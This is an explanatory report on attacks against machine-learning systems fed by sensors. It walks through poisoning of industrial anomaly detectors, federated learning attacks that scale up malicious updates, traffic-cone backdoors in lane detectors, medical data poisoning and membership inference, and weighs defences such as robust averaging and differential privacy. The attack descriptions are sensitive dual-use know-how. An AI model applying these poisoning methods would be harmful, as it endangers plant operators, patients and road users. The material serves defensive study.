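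Physical checks have done worse on the real SWaT plant, where they work only if a meter measures the right quantity. Nijsse and colleagues found that five relations extracted from normal data caught 12 of 35 attacks, and nine relations caught 20. Even so, *BALLAST* (2026) cites work by Menzel and colleagues in which comparing network traffic with physical measurements sharply reduced false alarms at a real energy installation.

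### When normal operation changes

Pumps wear, sensors age and operators change settings, so a detector trained once gradually stops matching its plant. When Koistinen and colleagues applied a model trained on SWaT's 2015 data to normal operation in 2017, it gave three or four false alarms an hour. Some industrial users consider one false alarm in six months too many. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set thresholds that only 1% of normal training readings exceeded. Four of five detectors flagged about 80% of the normal readings in SWaT's later test period.

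The obvious remedy is to keep retraining on recent data, but an attacker can supply some of that data. A simple detector shows the difficulty. Suppose it expects a level μ, rejects readings more than τ away from it, and after each accepted reading updates

new μ = (1 − w) × old μ + w × reading

An attacker who always reports a level just under τ above μ raises μ by almost w × τ with each update. With w = 0.2 and τ = 0.1 metres, that is almost two centimetres. The detector will accept a level one metre too high once μ has risen 0.9 metres, which takes about 45 updates. Halving τ increases the number of updates needed to about 95.

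A tighter threshold also makes it harder for the detector to follow real ageing. If wear shifts the true readings by v per update, μ eventually lags them by v ÷ w. The readings stay within the threshold only if v is no more than w × τ, which is also the fastest rate at which an attacker can move μ. In this simple detector, any setting that can follow two centimetres of wear per update therefore lets an attacker move μ just as fast.

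Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, demonstrated such steering on an autoencoder and recorded SWaT data. Their attacker controlled one water-level sensor and knew everything about the detector, which retrained only on readings that had raised no alarm. The simpler of their two programs first tested a false signal halfway between normal operation and the planned attack. If that set off the alarm, the program took a smaller step. Otherwise, the detector retrained on the false signal and the program tested one closer to the planned attack.

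When the autoencoder processed two time steps at once, false signals hid all seven planned attacks, with between one and 11 needed for each. When it processed 10 to 30 steps, one attack failed and most of the others needed more false signals. Lowering the alarm threshold also made attacks harder to hide, and Kravchik and colleagues could reduce it to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms. However, a few days of data are not enough to establish whether such a low threshold would suit a plant for years.

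A detector can also learn to treat an attack as normal even if nobody designed the attack to retrain it. Shi and colleagues updated their description of normal errors every hour from a 12-hour window, so the description came to include SWaT's ten-hour attack. For GDN, the chance that a random moment of attack scored higher than a random normal moment fell from 81% to 77%. Pausing updates while there were many alarms raised it to 80%. Across 15 pairings of detector and dataset, this chance averaged 75% without updates and 76% when all pairings were updated. The average rose to 81% when the researchers updated only the seven pairings whose errors had stayed high. They chose those seven using the complete recordings, which a plant operator would not have.

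Contaminated training data harms some detectors more than others. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, 2026) added attack data to the supposedly normal training data of 11 detectors. Those that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data were affected most, presumably because a few stored attack readings can make a similar attack look normal. Neural networks did moderately well, and several simpler statistical methods changed little. A detector's score on clean data did not predict how well it would withstand contamination.

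*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) proposes suspending anomaly decisions whenever the plant's behaviour changes significantly, until the model has retrained on the new behaviour. This would prevent a flood of false alarms after a planned change. But an attacker who could imitate such a change would disable the alarm during retraining and influence the data used to retrain the model. An operator could guard against this by confirming each change with the engineers before retraining starts. Slow attacks also risk being discovered by people, as Kravchik and colleagues note, because the longer an attack takes, the more likely someone is to notice it.

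## Corrupting what phones and vehicle fleets teach a shared model

A navigation service or a carmaker may train a model on readings from sensors in other people's phones and cars, whereas the operator of a water plant owns the sensors whose readings train its alarm. Anyone with a participating device can contribute to the shared model's training, so an attacker can influence it without breaking into the company's computers.

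Some companies collect the data itself. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) explains that Google combines location data from drivers' phones to estimate current traffic, and uses past traffic patterns to predict traffic later in a journey. In federated learning, the company instead receives only each device's changes to the model, which are called an update.

Federated learning on vehicles is still mostly experimental. Solooki reports in *From Pilot to Production* that most such projects in transport remain pilots, though Solooki works for a company that sells the technology. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes an exception, a platform that has trained driving models across several countries for more than a year without moving the raw data. Its participants appear to be a few sites with very large datasets rather than individual cars, so a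 driver could not send it a false update.

### How one update can outweigh nine others

The server usually combines the updates by weighted averaging. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, write the rule as

new model = old model + α₁δ₁ + α₂δ₂ + … + α_Kδ_K

Each δ is the update from one of the K participants, listing how much local training changed each of the model's weights. Each α is that participant's share of all the training examples, so the shares add up to 1.

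With ten equal participants, every α is 0.1. Suppose an attacker wants to raise a certain weight by 1.0, while each of the nine honest participants lowers it by 0.2. If the attacker sends +1.0, the weight changes by

0.1 × 1.0 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08

The honest participants win. If the attacker multiplies the update by ten and sends +10, the weight changes by

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.2 = +0.82

Multiplying by ten cancels the division by ten, and the honest updates undo only a small part of the attack. If the server accepts the number of training examples each participant reports, an attacker could also gain influence by exaggerating that number.

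### Turning a sandal into a sneaker

In work that Princeton University publicised in 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues tested this attack on 60,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing and footwear. They divided the pictures among ten simulated participants, one of them malicious. The attacker wanted the shared model to label one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. Unlike an evasion attack, this attack did not alter the picture.

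In each round, the attacker trained a copy of the model to give the wrong label, multiplied the update by ten and sent it to the server. The shared model was 63% confident that the sandal was a sneaker after two rounds, 93% after three and 99% after four. It still learned to classify other pictures well, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack. When the attacker chose ten pictures instead of one, the simple attack still worked but reduced the model's overall accuracy.

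Mislabelled data alone did not stop the shared model from labelling the sandal correctly. The researchers added 1,000 copies of the sandal, labelled as a sneaker, to the malicious participant's training data and had the participant follow the normal procedure. Averaging shrank the resulting update too much for it to change the label.

The server could have caught the simple attack. One check applies each update to the model separately and measures the resulting model's accuracy. The model with the attacker's update never came within 10% of the shared model's accuracy. Another check compares the updates with one another, and the attacker's looked different from the rest. Standard federated learning includes neither check.

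Bhagoji and colleagues then designed attacks to pass both checks. The attacker also trained on correctly labelled pictures and kept each update close to the honest participants' average from the previous round. This version passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds. In a further version, the attacker alternated between planting the wrong label and imitating honest updates, and avoided detection in almost every round. This attack took longer to work. The model's confidence in the wrong label was 17% after two rounds and 88% after four.

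A large fleet would be harder to attack this way. When the researchers simulated 100 participants and the server picked ten at random for each round, the wrong label sometimes disappeared in rounds that didn't include the attacker. If 1,000 cars took part in every round, the attacker would have to multiply the update by 1,000 to get the same effect, which would make it much easier to spot.

### Averages that resist extreme updates

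A server can replace the ordinary average with one that extreme values hardly affect. Suppose nine honest participants send these changes for one weight:

0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2

The attacker sends −20. The ordinary average is (9 − 20) ÷ 10 = −1.1, so the weight moves in the wrong direction. The median, the middle of the sorted values, is 1.0. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.975. The server repeats the calculation for every weight in the model.

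Another rule, Krum, selects a single participant's update, the one with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbours.

Bhagoji and colleagues defeated both Krum and the median in their ten-participant test. Krum does not divide the chosen update by ten, so the attacker had to multiply the malicious update only by two. The server selected that update in 26 of 40 rounds. Against the median, the attacker did not multiply the update, and the model's confidence in the wrong label was close to 90% in 11 of 14 rounds. Honest participants probably send different values for many of the weights, which would let a moderate false value shift the median.

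These rules were designed to stop attackers from ruining the whole model, so they were poorly suited to an attack that makes the model mislabel one sandal but still perform well overall. The median did stop the stealthier attack that switched between two aims, so an attack that evades one defence may fail against another.

A server can also limit the size, or norm, of each update. If ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes and L is the limit, the server replaces δ with

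δ × min(1, L ÷ ‖δ‖)

If honest updates are about as large as L, this limit undoes an attacker's tenfold enlargement of an update. But an attacker can still send updates just under the limit in every round, or control several devices. Three colluding participants out of ten could together move the model by up to 0.3 × L per round.

*Poster* (2026), a proposal for protecting shared driving models, considers attackers who coordinate in this way. These models predict how the traffic around a car will develop, and a planner uses the predictions. The attackers keep the prediction for the next moment accurate while making later ones worse. Suppose an unpoisoned model's error grows by 5% with each step and a poisoned model's by 20%. After one step, the errors are 1.05 and 1.20 times their starting size, a difference that a test could easily miss. After 20 steps, they are about 2.7 and 38 times their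 starting size.

Secure aggregation makes these checks harder. It protects participants' privacy by using cryptography to let the server calculate the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. For example, two phones can agree on a secret random number r. If their updates are 3 and 5, one sends 3 + r and the other sends 5 − r. The server learns that the total is 8 but not what either phone contributed, so it cannot calculate a median or run Krum in the usual way. Each phone could attach a cryptographic proof that its update is within the size limit, but a small update can still be malicious.

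### Honest devices that look like attackers

Suppose nine cars in a fleet drive in a dry region and a tenth drives in snow. The tenth car's update will differ from the others because it has learned something they have not. A median or trimmed mean may remove the changes that would help the model recognise a snow-covered lane. If the server loosens its rules to keep those changes, it also makes it easier for an attacker to corrupt the model.

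*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) reports that such differences weaken robust averaging and make attacks harder to detect. The best rule can also depend on how much the participants differ. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) compared a trimmed mean with Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, in systems that add random noise for privacy. With 15% of participants compromised, Multi-Krum protected better when everyone had similar data, and the trimmed mean did better when their data differed greatly. A company that cannot see its customers' data may not know which case applies.

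Poor connections have a similar effect. A car that has been offline may send an update calculated from an old version of the model. *Poster* points out that a server has to tolerate these late updates, and that an attacker can time and shape false ones to resemble them. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that robust averaging also struggles when vehicles continually learn by trial and error.

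All these defences depend on most participants being honest. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes excluding updates that differ sharply from the majority, but acknowledges that this fails if an attacker controls too much of the fleet. A software flaw shared by every car of one model could give an attacker that much control.

Vehicles can also share models directly, without a central server. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Demir and Erpek (2025) designed poisoning and backdoor attacks against such a network. They still argue that removing the server allows more effective defences and lets the network survive the loss of individual vehicles.

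### Traffic cones that activate a backdoor

An attacker who can alter a manufacturer's training images can plant a backdoor that an ordinary roadside object activates. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the trigger was a particular arrangement of two traffic cones. The researchers found no such arrangement in common traffic datasets, so the backdoor was unlikely to activate by accident.

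The researchers started with 3,626 training images, added the cones to between 20 and 100 of them, and redrew the lane boundaries in the wrong direction. They then trained four types of lane detector on the altered set. The attacker did not need to know which type the victim would use.

The table shows the effect as the average difference between the direction of the real lane and the direction the detector reported on 50 test images containing the cones.

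| Poisoned training images | SCNN | LaneATT | UltraFast | PolyLaneNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2° | 0.9° | 0.8° | 3.1° |
| 20 (0.6%) | 22.3° | 24.6° | 15.8° | 23.4° |
| 100 (2.8%) | 24.6° | 25.4° | 20.8° | 24.6° |

Twenty images did nearly as much damage as 100. On images without cones, the poisoned detectors were as accurate as the clean ones, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor. The researchers appear to have measured the angles in the camera image. If so, the angles do not show how sharply a car would turn.

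A person checking the training images might notice the redrawn lanes, so Han and colleagues developed a second method that exploits the way developers shrink images before training. An image can look normal at full size, with correct lane markings and no cones, but turn into a different image when a program shrinks it. The label that matched the full-size image does not match the smaller one. This method produced errors of 21° to 35°. The attacker must know how the developer shrinks images, but only a few methods are common.

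The researchers also tried the attack on two research vehicles, a small unmanned one and a car built for Baidu's Apollo driving software. The small vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. The paper gives examples from these road tests but no success rate, and neither vehicle was a consumer product.

A passer-by could not plant this backdoor just by putting cones on a road, because the attack also needs false labels or specially altered image files. A dishonest data supplier would be better placed to plant it. Car companies often pay other firms to label their images, and Han and colleagues based their attack on this practice.

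*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) tested a newer method with two types of cone on four closed roads, by day and at night. The backdoor worked in 57% of 100 photographs. When the researchers digitally added rain, blur or objects blocking part of the view, the rate fell to between 45% and 49%. The model had not been trained on photographs from these roads, which probably explains why the attack did worse there than in simulation.

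### A few hundred images in a medical collection

Hospitals also train models on data from many places. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, which then typically works at least 60% of the time. They argue that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Planting a backdoor in an image model took about 200 to 400 poisoned examples whether the model was trained on 10,000 pictures or a million.

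They attribute this to training going through the data several times. With three to five passes, 250 poisoned images change the model's weights 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean images there are. If 50 hospitals contributed 20,000 images each, those 250 would make up 0.025% of the collection. One employee could add them over a few weeks or months.

This seems to conflict with the sandal experiment, where 1,000 mislabelled copies had no effect, but two differences may explain it. Averaging reduced the malicious participant's influence to a tenth, whereas training on a central collection gives every image equal weight. The sandal also resembled thousands of correctly labelled sandals, while a backdoor's trigger appears in no clean image, so no correctly labelled example counteracts it. Most of the image experiments behind Abtahi and colleagues' figures used general picture collections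 and only some used medical ones, so the figures may differ for real hospital data.

A defender who can inspect the images has a good chance of finding the poisoned ones, at least when there are many. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a program that looks for groups of images that produce unusual values inside the trained model. In one test on 4,708 images from a pneumonia collection, the program found all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms. But 5% of those images were poisoned, 200 times the share in the 50-hospital example. The program also needs access to the images, which hospitals using federated learning do not send to the server.

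Federated learning gives a dishonest hospital another advantage, because every participant receives a copy of the model. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) simulated five institutions that shared a model for medical images. An attacker at one institution could use full access to the model to alter images in ways that severely reduced its accuracy (a white-box evasion attack), under all four training methods they tried. Some of the strongest alterations were visible by the paper's own measure.

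Live readings remain an easier target than training data because, as Elnawawy and colleagues note, an attacker needs fewer false inputs to cause one wrong answer than to poison a model. They consider poisoning most plausible in hospitals and diagnostic centres, where many patients share the same equipment. Someone who controlled a shared scanner or monitor for long enough could corrupt many patients' records, and a model trained on those records could harm patients the device had never measured.

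### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video of a handcart carrying 99 smartphones through Berlin. On Google Maps, the nearly empty streets turned from green to red, as if they were full of slow traffic. According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), each phone had its own SIM card and was using Maps for navigation.

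The phones sent genuine measurements of their slow movement along the street, but Google's system wrongly counted them as cars. Weckert got the idea from a May Day demonstration in Berlin, where the demonstrators had unintentionally caused the same error. He told Android Authority that the map showed a huge traffic jam although there was hardly a car nearby.

The cart mainly affected the live map, although people sometimes describe it as data poisoning. The jam disappeared when the cart stopped, or when a car drove past at normal speed. Poisoning would have changed the model that predicts future traffic, and the effect would have lasted after the phones left.

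The two can overlap if a company stores live data and trains on it later. Suppose a service predicts the speed on a street at noon on Mondays by averaging the last four Mondays. If the true speed is 45 km/h and a cart once produces a false reading of 5, the prediction falls to

(45 + 45 + 45 + 5) ÷ 4 = 35 km/h

The prediction recovers after four weeks, but an attacker who came back every Monday could bring it down to 5. Google's real method is more complicated, but Lau reports that in 2020 the company began prioritizing traffic patterns from the previous two to four weeks because the pandemic had made older ones unreliable. Discarding old data quickly helps a model recover from a single false jam, but it also shortens the time an attacker must keep up the deception.

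Google did not dispute the demonstration. A spokesperson said that Maps could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries but that "we haven't quite cracked traveling by wagon", according to WTOP's *Artist pulling wagon fakes out Google Maps* (2020).

### Whether anyone has poisoned a product in use

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning the training of a sensor-based product in use. In the vehicle experiments, researchers used models they had trained themselves. Abtahi and colleagues took their success rates from laboratory studies. They describe their eight hospital scenarios as possible threats, not recorded incidents, including one in which a radiology model misses disease in certain groups of patients.

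The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened. A backdoored model passes ordinary tests, and its mistakes may look like bias or normal error. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from expert judgement rather than measurement, that hospitals would often need 6 to 12 months to notice a poisoned model.

Tracing the source could take even longer. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* proposes recording where each update came from, which would let investigators check a suspicious vehicle's earlier contributions. If the system uses secure aggregation, however, the record would show which vehicles took part in a round but not what each one sent.

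## What a trained model reveals about the people whose data it learned from

Secure aggregation can hide each phone's or hospital's update from the server, but anyone who can query the finished model may still find out whose data went into it. Membership inference tests this one person at a time. The attacker needs a record of the person, such as a heart recording or an X-ray, and checks whether the model's output for that record resembles its output for training data.

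### Why models are more confident on training data

Training raises the probability that a model gives to the correct label of each training example. Some of the improvement comes from patterns that also hold for new examples. The rest comes from details that only the training examples have. Learning these details is called overfitting, and it makes the model more confident on the training examples than on others.

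Accuracy alone can hide much of this gap. A more sensitive measure is the loss, which for one example is

loss = −ln(probability given to the correct label)

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The network correctly labelled 99.9% of its training pictures and 93.6% of new ones. Its average loss was about 71 times as high on new pictures (0.227) as on training pictures (0.003). Those losses correspond to probabilities of 80% and 99.7% for the correct label.

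The simplest attack flags a record as a training member when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker can train shadow models, which imitate the target but learn from data the attacker controls, so the attacker knows which records are members. The true-positive rate is the share of members the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags by mistake. Then

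advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

Suppose an attacker tests 100 people whose data is in a clinic's training set and 100 whose data is not, and flags 70 of the first group and 40 of the second as members. The attack's advantage is the difference between the two rates, 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Random guessing has an advantage of zero because it flags both groups equally often.

### A few near-certain identifications

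In that example, 40 of the 110 people flagged were not members, so the attacker cannot be sure about anyone. Another attack might flag ten members and nobody else. Its advantage would be only 0.10, but those ten people would have lost almost all their privacy. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues that researchers should measure how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, because an average can hide the risk to the most vulnerable people. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) adds that this measure fits European data protection law, where the test is whether someone is "reasonably likely" to single a person out.

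The choice of measure can greatly change how attacks compare. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) tested several attacks on a model trained on CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes. A simple threshold on the loss was right 75% of the time, and the Likelihood-Ratio Attack (LiRA) 80%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold found 0.14% of members (images used in training) and LiRA found 25.7%.

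LiRA does better because it takes into account how difficult each record is. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it, and calculates

likelihood ratio = probability of the observed confidence if the record is a member ÷ probability of the same confidence if it is not

Suppose shadow models are 99% confident about an ordinary heartbeat whether or not they were trained on it. A confidence of 99% would then not be evidence of membership. For an unusual heartbeat, they might be about 95% confident if they were trained on it and 60% if they were not, so a confidence of 95% would be strong evidence of membership. An attack that used the same confidence threshold for every heartbeat would still rank the unusual one as less likely to be a member than the ordinary one.

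### Why removing names is not enough

Signals from the body can identify people even without a name attached. The shape of a person's heartbeat stays fairly stable, and researchers have used it to recognise individuals. Fitness trackers record heart rate, gait and movement. The review *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) reports that studies matched such data to individuals with high accuracy after the names had been removed, and that small fragments could be enough. Location can also identify people, since few people share both a home and a workplace.

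Someone who has a named recording from a fitness app could look for the same person in a collection of medical recordings stored without names. Membership inference, which tests whether a person's data was used to train a model, extends this risk to unpublished collections. If a clinic treats only one illness and trains a model on its patients' data, learning that someone is in the training set also reveals their illness.

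*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the attacker must already know something about the person. An attacker who needs most of a patient's medical record to run the test may learn little from it. The danger is greater if a short recording or a few facts are enough.

### Heart recordings, X-rays and daily routes

Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested whether an attacker could tell whose heart recordings had been used to train a model. They attacked four types of model that convert recordings into lists of numbers called embeddings. They trained each type separately on five public collections and set the attacks to a false-positive rate of 1%. When the attacker could see the embeddings, the attack identified every tested member of a collection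 of heart-failure patients for two of the four types. For a much larger collection of people with high blood pressure, it identified at most 27.5%.

Hiding the embeddings helped only partly. An attacker who could see just one score for each piece of a recording still found up to 62.5% of the heart-failure patients and 13.7% of those with high blood pressure.

These rates probably overstate the risk to individuals. The non-members came from other collections, so the attack may have detected differences in equipment or processing as well as differences between people. Wang and colleagues consider it a privacy risk if an attacker can tell which institution contributed data, but an attacker who holds a recording made at a clinic may already know that the patient went there. The heart-failure group was also small, so its false-positive rate is based on few people.

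*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026), a study of chest X-rays, avoided the first problem by taking members and non-members from the same public collection, CheXpert. Askari and Golnari sampled 15,000 patients, used existing image models to convert the X-rays into embeddings, and trained 200 small classifiers on the embeddings, each using a random half of 10,500 patients.

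Against the combination that leaked most, the attack identified 12.4% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Replacing the final neural network with a simpler linear classifier cut this to 2.9% with about the same diagnostic performance. The image model in both cases had already learned from CheXpert, so the figures may not apply to a hospital's own images.

Unusual patients were easier to identify. However, the attack did not work better on patients whose embeddings revealed more about their sex, age or race. Erasing much of this information from the embeddings left the leakage unchanged, so a hospital could not have protected its patients this way.

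A false-positive rate of 0.1% does not mean that 99.9% of the people an attacker flags are members. If a share π of the people tested are members, the share of flags that are correct is

π × true-positive rate ÷ (π × true-positive rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

For the leakiest X-ray classifier, 99% of the people the attack flags as members of the training set really are members if half the people tested are, but only 56% if 1% are. Jebreel and colleagues criticise earlier studies for assuming an even split, because a training set usually contains a small part of the population. A real attacker must also set the threshold for flagging someone without knowing who is in the target model's training set, which makes the false-positive rate harder to control.

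Models that predict where people will go next can reveal more than whether a person's data was used in training. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) describe an attacker who gives the model a person's known workplace and lets it continue the route, perhaps to the person's home or a medical clinic. To separate memorisation from ordinary prediction, they compared the model's confidence in a person's real route with its confidence in plausible routes based on people with similar habits.

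They tested several kinds of model on three public datasets with between 6,132 and 99,610 users. In some settings, up to 85% of the training routes showed strong signs of memorisation, and an attacker would need fewer attempts to reconstruct the more strongly memorised routes. People with regular routines were more exposed, whereas in the X-ray study unusual patients were. This is probably because someone who makes the same journey every day gives the model many copies of that journey.

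Researchers carried out all these attacks as tests. When Nathans interviewed Liwei Song of the Princeton group, Song knew of no privacy attack on a model in real use. But researchers had already attacked models built with commercial cloud services, and in one case could tell whether a person had visited a certain place.

### How resisting evasion can weaken privacy

The Princeton group reported in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) that some defences against evasion make membership inference easier. They tested six defences on three image datasets. Three of the defences used adversarial training, and the other three used certified training, which aims to guarantee that no change to the input below a set size can alter the model's answer.

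The table shows the attacker's advantage, in percentage points, for ordinary models and for the model that leaked the most under each type of defense. The researchers chose the thresholds that worked best, so a real attacker would probably do somewhat worse.

| Training pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 photographs of 38 people's faces (Yale Face) | 11.7 | 37.7 | 52.1 |
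| 60,000 pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 14.2 | 29.0 | 5.3 |
| 50,000 photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 14.9 | 51.3 | Not tested on the full collection |

The proposed explanation is that these defences increase the influence of each training example. Ordinary training fits the model to a picture, while adversarial training also fits it to many slightly altered versions of that picture. The resulting protection is weaker on new pictures. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model correctly labelled 96% of altered training pictures but only 47% of altered new ones. An attacker can therefore alter a picture and check whether the model remains confident, which suggests that the picture was in the training data.

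Song and colleagues tested the explanation by removing a few training pictures and retraining the models. Removing a picture changed a model's confidence in it more with adversarial training than with ordinary training. Protecting against larger alterations also increased the leakage. Certified training did not increase leakage on the clothing pictures, apparently because those models fitted even their training data poorly.

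Later work largely confirmed the effect but found exceptions. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) proved for a simple model that adversarial training can either increase or reduce overfitting, depending on the number of training examples and the size of the alterations. Experiments on image datasets gave consistent results.

The 2022 study that compared LiRA with simpler attacks suggested that the earlier tests may have been misleading, because they used an attack based on the model's confidence, which tends to miss the examples a model has memorised most. When the study repeated the comparison using LiRA at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, adversarial training increased the share of CIFAR-10 members found from 8.2% to 23.8%, and of CIFAR-100 members from 34.2% to 68.6%. But a newer form of adversarial training resisted evasion better on CIFAR-10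 and leaked less, with 10.6% of members found. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the conflict between resisting evasion and limiting leakage by choosing a better method. These experiments used general image collections, so the size of the effect for medical or movement data is uncertain.

Protecting training data may also make a model easier to fool. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model to reconstruct what its training data looked like, such as a person's face. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) finds that recent defences counter this attack by making models rely on patterns that small changes to the input can disrupt.

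### Differential privacy and its cost for rare patients

Standard measures against overfitting can reduce leakage without making a model less accurate. When Jebreel and colleagues used more varied training pictures and other such measures on CIFAR-10, the share of training pictures that the LiRA attack identified, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures reduced the share to 0.5% and raised accuracy on new pictures from 93.6% to 97.0%. LiRA identified 0.11% of the training pictures for a traffic-sign model trained in this way, barely more than chance. A stronger attack could still succeed despite these measures.

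Differential privacy offers a guarantee. It requires that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any result of training. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible trained models, then

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Practical versions usually add a very small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side. Without it, the definition limits every membership attack, including ones nobody has invented yet:

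true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

With ε = 1, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, so the formula no longer rules out finding all of them.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. The CheXpert sample contained about three X-rays per patient. If the guarantee covers single X-rays with ε = 1, the factor for a patient with three is e³, or about 20, and the limit rises from 0.27% to 2%. A heart monitor can produce thousands of segments for one person, so its developer would need to limit each person's total influence on the model.

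The usual way to protect privacy during training is to cap the effect of each example on each update and then add random noise. The noise obscures rare conditions more than common ones. Suppose each patient can move a weight by at most 1 and the noise has a typical size of 20. If 1,000 patients share a pattern, they can move the weight by up to 1,000, so the noise hardly matters. Five patients with a rare disease can move it by at most 5, which the noise easily hides. Reducing the noise would help the model learn the rare disease but weaken everyone's privacy.

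Jebreel and colleagues write that differential privacy inevitably makes models less useful and requires much more computing, which has limited its adoption. Hayes cites 2019 work by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov in which differential privacy increased errors far more for poorly represented groups than for the average. A hospital therefore faces a difficult choice, because patients with unusual scans are among the easiest to identify from an ordinary model but may receive the least accurate diagnoses from one trained with differential privacy.

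## Why these systems are harder to secure than ordinary software

Differential privacy makes models less accurate, but it gives the people in the training data a precise privacy guarantee. Defences against altered inputs often reduce accuracy too, and few of them guarantee anything. More fundamentally, developers cannot fully specify what a correct output is, and they cannot repair a trained model by changing a few known lines of code. Ordinary software is also insecure, and criminals attack it far more often.

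### No complete rule for a correct answer

In 2014, researchers found a serious flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a program that many websites use for encryption. One computer could send another a short message, state the message's length and ask for the message back. If the stated length was longer than the message, OpenSSL filled the rest of its reply with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords. The standard for these messages already required programs to discard such requests. Engineers could therefore see that the code broke a rule and could check the corrected code against that rule for every possible message.

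No exact rule exists for recognising a pedestrian, who may be crouching, pushing a pram, wearing a costume or half hidden behind a van. Engineers can only collect labelled examples and measure how often the model's answers match the labels.

If a model makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen test pictures, engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar pictures is below about 3 ÷ n. After 30,000 tests without a mistake, that limit is about one error in 10,000. But the limit applies only to pictures chosen in the same way as the test pictures, and an attacker searches for pictures that the model gets wrong.

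Even without an attacker, a small change can take a model outside the conditions it was trained under. The National Academies describe a machine-learning drone pilot that beat the Swiss racing champion by half a second. When the track changed slightly, human champions easily outperformed it.

Engineers can still write partial rules. An insulin pump can block any dose above a fixed limit, and a water plant can check water levels against flows. Zhang and colleagues' *SoK* describes similar monitors for driving software, which check for unsafe plans or commands, whatever the cause. Such checks work best against large or lasting errors. A dose limit can prevent a huge overdose but cannot catch a moderately wrong dose, because the right dose depends on the patient's true glucose level.

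### Encryption cannot show that a scene is genuine

Encryption and digital signatures protect a reading, such as a medical scan, only after the sensor has made it. If a camera signs its picture of a stop sign covered in stickers, the signature will still be valid.

A road authority could print a digitally signed code on every sign, including the sign's location so that nobody could reuse the code elsewhere. This might stop false signs, but it would not help a car detect that someone had removed or covered a sign. It also would not help with recognizing pedestrians, who carry no codes.

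A sensor that sends out its own signal can vary the signal and check that the echo matches, as lidars with pulse fingerprinting do. A camera sends out no signal, so the car has to compare its picture with other evidence, such as a map, earlier pictures or data from another sensor. Vehicles can also compare observations with one another, but Zhang and colleagues note that this depends on good communication and on how far the vehicles can trust each other's data.

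### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training tries to make the model itself harder to fool. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues expressed it as one problem inside another:

minimise over w the average of [ maximum over δ of loss(w, x + δ, y) ], with every change in δ between −ε and +ε

The model's weights are w, a training picture is x and its correct label is y. The attacker's change to the picture is δ, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The loss measures how wrong the model is. Solving the inner problem gives the most damaging change to each picture, and solving the outer problem gives the weights with the lowest average loss under those changes.

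Adversarial training alters each training picture in several small steps that increase the loss, then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered picture correctly. With ten steps, training takes about eleven times the usual computation. These steps may miss the most damaging change, so adversarial training does not prove that a model is safe.

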